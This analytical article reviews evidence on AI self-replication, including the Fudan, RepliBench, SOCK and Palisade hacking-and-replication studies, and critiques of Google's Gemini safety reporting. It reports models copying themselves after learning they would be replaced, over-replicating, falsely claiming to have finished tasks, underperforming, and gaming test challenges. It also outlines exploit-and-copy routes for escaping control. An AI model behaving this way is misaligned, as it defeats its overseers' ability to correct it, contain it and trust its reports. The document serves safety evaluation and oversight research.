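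Three of the 32 models were Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues plot individual success rates in a chart but discuss no Gemma result in their text, so it is unclear whether any Gemma model was among the 11. The Gemma models were at a disadvantage because they could hold only about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for most of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. When that space ran out, the scaffold deleted the oldest part of the conversation. Runs could be long (one successful Qwen run took 32 steps), so a Gemma agent could have lost track of its early steps.

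Google also gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma its ten self-proliferation challenges, and the model completed none. If it succeeded in the Fudan test, that would suggest that copying itself was easier than Google's challenges, or that the Fudan scaffold was better.

### Whether Google's tests missed an ability

Pan and colleagues suspect that Google DeepMind and OpenAI got reassuring results because their tests did not fully draw out their models' abilities. They write that the open models they tested rank far below Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's o1 on many public leaderboards, and reason that if weaker models can replicate, the stronger ones should be able to as well. They published their own scaffold, which made the model explain its situation, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead before each action.

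The claim that the open models were weaker is doubtful for Gemini 1.0. Google released it in December 2023, while the successful models that Pan and colleagues focus on date from September to December 2024. On Google's own challenges, Gemma 2 27B, an open model from June 2024, passed more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A year of progress in open models could explain much of the gap, even if Google's testing was good. The argument is stronger for o1, which OpenAI tested in late 2024.

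The tasks also differed in ways that made the Fudan test easier:

- **Access.** The agent received a passkey that worked. Its "resource acquisition" milestone consisted of logging in and requesting a container.
- **The target.** The second container had a powerful graphics processor and no defences, and nobody tried to remove the copy.
- **The weights.** The agent's weights were in its own folder, next to the scripts for starting the model. It did not have to get past any security to reach them.

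The last difference matters most for Gemini, because a Gemini agent could not copy itself in the Fudan sense without first getting its weights out of Google. A copy of its scaffold alone would still depend on Google's service.

Pan and colleagues defend supplying the machine by arguing that people increasingly give agents access to other devices, for example to help manage servers. An agent might also come across login details while reading files. This argument is reasonable for an agent built on open weights, but access to another device does not help an agent copy itself if its weights are on a protected server elsewhere.

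The Fudan test was harder than Google's in one respect, because the agent had to complete every step in a single run. Gemini 1.0's agents could not finish installing a Bitcoin wallet, which looks simpler than installing a language model and its scaffold on a new machine. A poor scaffold might explain part of that failure. The Fudan results give good reason to suspect that Google under-elicited Gemini, but they cannot establish it, because Pan and colleagues did not run Gemini or repeat Google's tasks. Running the open models on Google's challenges in both scaffolds would separate the scaffold's effect from the task's.

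### RepliBench and the steps that still failed

*RepliBench*, which UK AISI released in 2025, tests whether agents can obtain much of what the Fudan researchers supplied. In one task, the agent has to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks. In others, it has to steal weights from servers with different levels of security, or deploy a copy of itself that can then deploy another copy on a different machine.

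According to the abstract of *RepliBench*, UK AISI's researchers tested five frontier models on the benchmark's 86 tasks. UK AISI's post introducing the benchmark puts the number of models at seven and the number of tasks at both 65 and 86. The abstract names only the best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the post names none of the models, so neither shows whether the researchers tested a Gemini model.

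| Part of replication | What the models could do | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Rent suitable cloud servers, make cryptocurrency payments and sometimes persuade simulated people to give money | Identity checks of the kind banks use |
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights out under simple security | More realistic defences |
| Copying onto computers and staying there | Write self-propagating programs | Setting up robust, lasting deployments of agents |

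Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest variants. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would pass about half the time. The 15 families therefore include work that the model could do occasionally but not reliably.

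The identity check required the agent to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity document. Every model failed, some after trying to draw the card with simple graphics code. UK AISI expected newer image generators to improve these scores substantially. It also noted that a human accomplice could get a model past this barrier to ordinary financial services.

Some models may have scored below their real ability because of how they behaved. Some claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A user who removed a model's safety training might get better performance from it.

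According to UK AISI, a model that cannot do all the benchmark's component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The Fudan experiment tests whether models can combine the components, but it leaves out several of the hardest ones.

### The rise from 5% to 60%

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, later reported rapid progress. On 11 of the 20 *RepliBench* evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are average success rates over ten attempts per task, so occasional luck raises them less than it raises the pass@10 scores.

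UK AISI nevertheless considers models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete many of them in sequence undetected. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each stage would pass four independent stages without a retry about 13% of the time, and a visible failure could alert a defender.

The average also hides uneven progress. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto the computers and keeping access to them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* attributes the real-world caveat partly to trouble accessing new computing resources, but UK AISI lists obtaining them among the models' strengths.

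UK AISI does not name the models, so none of these figures shows how Gemini changed. The institute also warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often could not fine-tune them and did not always build a scaffold for each one.

### A small test that names Gemini

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and three Claude models on five simple replication tasks. The agent had to copy its own code, start a new process, keep a hidden process running, schedule a program to restart, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. Both Gemini models passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and the Claude models each passed two.

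This result is much weaker evidence than the perfect scores suggest. The "copy" contains the agent's code but not the model weights, so it would still have to call Google's service. Each model seems to have attempted each task only once. It is also hard to believe that GPT-5 could not perform three such basic operations, so refusals or quirks of the test probably lowered some scores.

Raizada and colleagues combine success, speed, stealth and resource use into a single score, which is even harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the eight models, with 7.58 out of 100, because it was slow and used too many resources on some tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.76, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed only two tasks. The pass counts are more useful, and suggest that by 2025 Gemini agents could handle the simplest file and process operations in replication. This is unsurprising,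 since Google was also testing these models on machine learning engineering.

### Copying onto a hacked machine in 2026

In May 2026, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues. Their agents lacked the main convenience of the Fudan experiment, a login for the target machine. The agents had to find a flaw in the machine's web application, use it to obtain credentials, then transfer a model and scaffold and get them running.

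Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs that it did not refuse. Models available only as remote services could not copy their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of a Qwen model to install instead. Success rose sharply between releases:

| Developer | 2025 models | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 6%; Claude Opus 4.5, 16% | Claude Opus 4.6, 81% |
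| OpenAI | GPT-5, 0%; GPT-5.1, 0% | GPT-5.4, 33% |

These rates also leave out refusals, which matter more for some models than others. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and succeeded in about 15% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 73% of all runs.

The models were usually good at breaking in but differed much more in what they did afterwards. This fits UK AISI's finding that installing and maintaining copies was harder than getting hold of a machine. Claude Opus 4.6's result suggests that installation, at least, had become much less of an obstacle by early 2026.

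A copy could also make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread one after another to three rented machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This was one demonstration on machines they had made vulnerable. In repeated laboratory trials with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

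Air and colleagues gave each target a single, easily exploited flaw, and no defender responded. Each target also had hardware capable of running the model, which most poorly secured machines on the internet probably lack. The agents did not have to pay for anything or keep control of a machine while someone tried to remove them. The experiment therefore fills the gap on access to machines but does not test the resource and persistence problems that *RepliBench* covers.

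The researchers did not test Gemini. A Gemini agent could take the same test by installing an open model, as Claude and GPT did. Success would show that it could set up other agents on machines it had broken into, which Google counts as part of maintaining a network of agents. Gemini might still be unable to escape from Google, because the test would involve copying the open model rather than Gemini itself.

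### Copying without an instruction to copy

In most of these experiments, researchers told the agent to replicate. Pan and colleagues also tried a less direct prompt with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The agent read a notice that a new version would permanently replace it, along with an instruction to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues treat this as replication without explicit instructions, but an instruction to keep the system running comes close to asking for a copy. They describe a single successful run and don't report how often the agent copied itself, so the result is weak evidence of a general tendency.

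Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied self-replication tendencies in 21 models. In one scenario, an agent managed an overloaded online service and could add copies of itself to share the work. More than half of the models tended to create more copies than necessary. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated successfully in all ten trials, but Qwen exceeded the necessary number every time and Claude never did.

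The finding is less alarming than it may sound, because the task called for some extra copies and the agent made them with one command telling the server software to run more instances. The test measures whether a model stops at the right number of copies, not whether it would try to escape its developer. The finding still supports Zhang and colleagues' main point that a success rate is a poor measure of risk, since two models with the same ability behaved very differently. Their main results for this scenario include no Gemini model.

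UK AISI reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. This is consistent with the other experiments, in which agents copied themselves because a person asked them to or because their assigned task encouraged it.

### Where the results agree and clash with Google's

Pan and colleagues differ most from Google over the word "replication". They say that current systems have crossed a red line, whereas Google found no strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0. These findings can both be correct, because copying a folder of weights to a machine that is already available is only one part of self-proliferation. *RepliBench* is closer to Google's tests in design and outcome. In both, models completed many steps but could not do everything that independent survival would require.

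Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the Fudan experiment as weak evidence that AI can replicate autonomously and *RepliBench* as weak evidence that it cannot. Because the two conflict, the overall case is "speculative" under their rules, which describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the ability is unlikely. They note that neither study shows sustained replication through realistic obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

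The label overstates the disagreement, since the two studies tested different things. It is also partly out of date, because Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025 and so did not consider the Palisade results. Those results weaken one part of the case against replication, the claim that models could not get onto a machine and install a working copy unaided. They do not weaken the part about money or long-term persistence.

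The independent work mainly shows how quickly Google's old scores for Gemini could have become outdated. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed none of the ten challenges in 2024, and Claude went from 16% to 81% on a harder chain of tasks between November 2025 and February 2026. Other developers also gave self-replication less weight over this period. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

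## How forecasters and commentators judged the rate of improvement

Google's public self-proliferation scores cover only two generations of Gemini, too few to show how fast the ability is improving. Forecasters tried to predict the pace before later models existed, and commentators judged it from each release. Missing reports made both tasks harder.

### The eight superforecasters

For its 2024 study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Google DeepMind hired eight superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shared the paper. The company asked them, among other things, when models would cross some of the tests' thresholds. Google had run the tests in January 2024, a month after releasing Gemini 1.0, so the results covered a single generation.

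The post does not repeat the forecasters' dates or specify which thresholds they considered. The last public self-proliferation result is Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0 of 10, and Google has since dropped its direct tests. Even with exact dates, nobody outside Google could tell, for example, whether a forecast that a model would pass in 2025 was right.

Related skills have improved quickly since then. UK AISI found that models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by its 2025 trends report. Such work includes installing and repairing software, which Gemini 1.0's agents did badly. This improvement makes an early date look more plausible than a late one, but software tasks don't require an agent to earn money or keep copies of itself running.

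Forecasters have a mixed record on AI in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from November and December 2025 and concludes that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that a different group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research.

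The difference may come from who answered. Half of the people in Epoch AI's analysis expected high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do people's work as well as they can) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. People who already expect fast progress will forecast well in a year when progress is fast. Both results suggest that eight other forecasters might have given Google quite different dates, but neither shows whether Google's eight were too cautious.

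A more recent forecast does give dates, but for machine learning research instead of self-proliferation. In Metaculus' *Dates that Google reports an AI reached these machine learning R&D risk levels* (2025), six forecasters predicted when Google would first report that a model had reached each of its two research levels. They put the first report at 11 February 2029 for "Autonomy level 1" (now called automation) and 24 February 2029 for "Uplift level 1" (now called acceleration).

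Google's reports up to Gemini 4 Argon are consistent with those dates, but a forecast for 2029 is hard to contradict in 2026. The question's meaning also changed after it opened in July 2025, because two months later Google narrowed the uplift level to models that have already sped up AI development. The forecast depends on what Google chooses to report, so a model could have the ability well before the question resolves.

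### Mowshowitz on Gemini 1.0

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Google's safety results for Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 3, so his posts are probably the closest thing to a continuous outside judgement.

In *AI #57*, from March 2024, he focused mainly on whether the tests could measure progress at all. Gemini 1.0 Ultra did worse than the smaller Pro on many persuasion tasks and, as he read the chart, on five of the nine self-proliferation tasks, although Ultra was clearly stronger on other benchmarks. He suggested that fine-tuning had damaged Ultra and that the tests could fail to show which model was more capable, which he thought pointed to "potentially severe problems".

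A researcher on the study replied that he had misread the chart, and that Pro had won only the four hardest tasks, where the scores were noisiest. The correction weakens the self-proliferation half of his evidence.

However, the researcher's explanation of the persuasion results supports his broader worry. In one test, the model had to persuade a person to click a link, and simply repeating the request worked surprisingly well. Pro may have scored higher because it followed its instruction more mechanically, without being more persuasive. A test that can rank two models from the same generation by a habit like this can also misstate how much the next generation has improved.

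Mowshowitz also questioned the "safety buffer" in Google's graph of its early warnings, the gap between the warning threshold and the dangerous level. The buffer works only if a model's ability rises by less than that gap from one test to the next. He accepted that a large enough buffer would probably work, but thought it might need to be very large.

Gemini 1.0's scores could not settle this, because one generation's results don't show how much the next will improve. Later results for another developer's models suggest he was right to worry. In Palisade Research's replication test, Claude's success rate rose from 16% to 81% between two consecutive Opus releases. If Anthropic had set an alarm at 50% on that task, the first model to trigger it would already have scored 81%. This is one task and one pair of models, but jumps that large are evidently possible.

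He also asked how a safety evaluation differs from an ordinary benchmark. The researcher answered that benchmark designers usually want existing models to show "signs of life", so that developers can measure improvements, whereas Google's team did not require this of its tests for dangerous capabilities. That is reasonable for detecting a specific harm, but it makes a trend harder to measure, because a model can improve for several generations while still scoring zero.

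### Mowshowitz on Gemini 1.5

In May 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Gemini 1.5 Report* had a second generation to compare. Across all the dangerous-capability tests, he saw marginal gains in almost any activity but "nothing actively scary", which matched his existing view of models at about GPT-4's level. He also thought the testing process looked robust.

Gemini 1.5 Pro completed none of the ten challenges, which is good evidence that it was not yet dangerous but much weaker evidence about how fast Gemini models were improving. The ten challenges were not a random sample of the work that self-proliferation involves, and Mowshowitz did not claim to have found a trend.

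More importantly for the rate, he also notes in the post that Google improves its models "incrementally and silently over time". Google claimed that the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was substantially better than the February version, and the operators of a public leaderboard found it significantly stronger than the April version. Several models therefore shared the name "Gemini 1.5 Pro" within a few months, and the score of 25 out of 45 milestones may apply to only one of them.

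Measuring the rate of improvement requires a date and a fixed model version for each score. Without them, part of an apparent jump between generations may be gradual improvement in the earlier model, updated under the same name. Mowshowitz asked how often Google should repeat its tests if updates were continuous, and considered the framework's three-month interval reasonable for the time being. Publishing results every three months would have shown much more about the pace of improvement than publishing one set of scores per generation.

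### Mowshowitz on Gemini 3

In November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in *Gemini 3*. The report had no self-proliferation scores. He considered its machine learning research section the most important and agreed with Google that the model was not especially close to real trouble.

He cited the chart of five RE-Bench tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly worse than a human on the set, while Gemini 3 Pro was ahead on two tasks, one of them by a lot, and getting close on a third. He added that the model had two hours to match what a person did in eight. That comparison favors Gemini because its scores on most tasks came from the best of many two-hour runs.

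The five tasks show that Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor at some research engineering, but they are too few to estimate when a model will reach the research levels. Such an estimate is even harder because most of the gain came from two tasks and Google does not publish the alert threshold. Mowshowitz's conclusion that the model was "not there yet" holds up fairly well because it depends less on the size of the gain than on how much easier the benchmark is than real research.

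He was less reassured about cybersecurity, where the number of hard challenges solved rose from 6 to 11 of 12. He called this "a rather large jump" and suspected Google of downplaying the model's usefulness to attackers. If the 12 challenges are a sample of a wider class of hacking problems and the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Google had also given the newer model more tools and steps. The jump is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

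Mowshowitz found the result more troubling because the model took unintended shortcuts on two of the challenges, in effect hacking the test itself. This is a fair point about self-proliferation, since an agent looking for a machine to run on gains just as much from a route the defenders did not anticipate.

On stealth and situational awareness, he saw no alarming change in the scores but doubted Google's argument that weakness in both skills kept the model's deception from causing severe harm. He thought a highly capable, severely misaligned model could do catastrophic damage without either skill. If he is right, low stealth scores are a poor replacement for the autonomy tests Google dropped.

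One reader replied with a concrete version of this objection. Programmers often let coding assistants modify code and then run the automated tests without supervision, which lets a model run any code. The reader saw this as the easiest way for a malicious model to "escape". The reply included no measurements, and running code on a programmer's laptop is still far from maintaining a network of agents. But these users have already granted the access that a model in a stealth test must obtain secretly.

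### Why a few tasks are not enough

TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI progress on abilities relevant to takeover scenarios, says in *Self-proliferation* that Google DeepMind's and METR's suites "contain only a few tasks", which makes it hard to track progress in numbers. The site uses UK AISI's *RepliBench* instead because it has 86 tasks and covers more recent models.

Suppose one model completes none of ten tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of a wider class. Its successor would have to complete five for the improvement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test. With 86 tasks, six would be enough. A ten-task suite could therefore miss a rise in the success rate from zero to 30% or 40%, while an 86-task suite could detect a rise to about 7%.

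This overstates the advantage somewhat, because the 86 tasks belong to 20 families, and a model that fails one task in a family will often fail others in it. Google tried to get more information from ten tasks by dividing them into 45 milestones, but these are even less independent, since several of them belong to the same challenge.

Adding tasks also does not help if nobody runs them on new models. TakeOverBench lists scores for seven OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 at 13% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68%, and notes that the data has not been updated for 13 months. The chart shows a clear upward trend for the field up to February 2025, but Gemini's place on it is unknown.

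### The dispute over missing reports

Critics have complained about the timing and content of Google's safety reporting. Complaints about timing grew in April 2025 because Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released without a model card. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international commitment on AI safety by releasing the model without details of its safety testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

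A reader replying to Mowshowitz's post gave Google credit for publishing Gemini 3 Pro's model card and safety results along with the model, instead of a month later. For judging a trend, however, missing scores are a bigger problem than late reports, because a late report that includes scores still adds a data point.

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the Gemini 3 Pro report was that Google withheld key numbers. In a test of manipulation, for example, 610 people discussed a topic with a chatbot or read flashcards containing common arguments. Google reported odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 but not the underlying success rates. An odds ratio of 3.5 could mean the success rate rose from 1% to 3.4%, or from 50% to 78%. Readers cannot tell which, so they cannot usefully compare the result with a later model's.

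Mowshowitz inferred that the missing manipulation figures must be bad, since Google would otherwise have published them. The suspicion is fair, but the same inference would be risky for self-proliferation, because Google had dropped that whole risk domain, not just the numbers.

Google again published less safety information in early 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz called Google's brief summary of its framework tests "way better than nothing" but still unacceptable for a model that might be at the frontier. Shortly before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google had updated Deep Think, its mode for harder reasoning, without publishing any safety results. After correcting an initial statement, Google said that its framework did not require a report for the update, but that it had run extra tests and would share them soon.

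Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that this creates a bad incentive, because companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny they might have avoided by publishing nothing. Google's 2024 self-proliferation scores likewise drew detailed criticism of its methods, which it would not have faced if it had published only a sentence saying that it had found nothing alarming.

Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that the critics had missed a deeper problem, which is that most safety frameworks were written before a model's ability depended heavily on how much computing it uses to answer. He suggested that testers ask, for instance, what a model could do with a good scaffold and $1,000 of computing. Mowshowitz agreed that computing matters but thought Google should still have done more testing. If the new mode was no better than what users could already build, he argued, Google should have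 tested Gemini 3 Pro with a comparable setup when it released that model, and if the mode was better, it needed its own tests.

Brown's proposal would also make generations easier to compare, because published costs would help to separate a better model from extra computing.

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, the company publishes full evaluation results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. Only the summary could be found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Longer reports can also be unclear, and Mowshowitz found many scores in the Argon report hard to interpret.

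The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of developers' tests shows what Google tested and what it left out, but not how quickly scores are rising. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gave Google zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Google had answered that it used "most of these industry methods" without specifying which. That item does not concern dangerous capabilities, but Google's answer resembles what Mowshowitz complained about, general descriptions in place of specifics.

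Outsiders can assess Google's claims more closely when it publishes a full argument. In April 2026, external reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers, and found important concerns. Google has not published a comparable case about self-proliferation.
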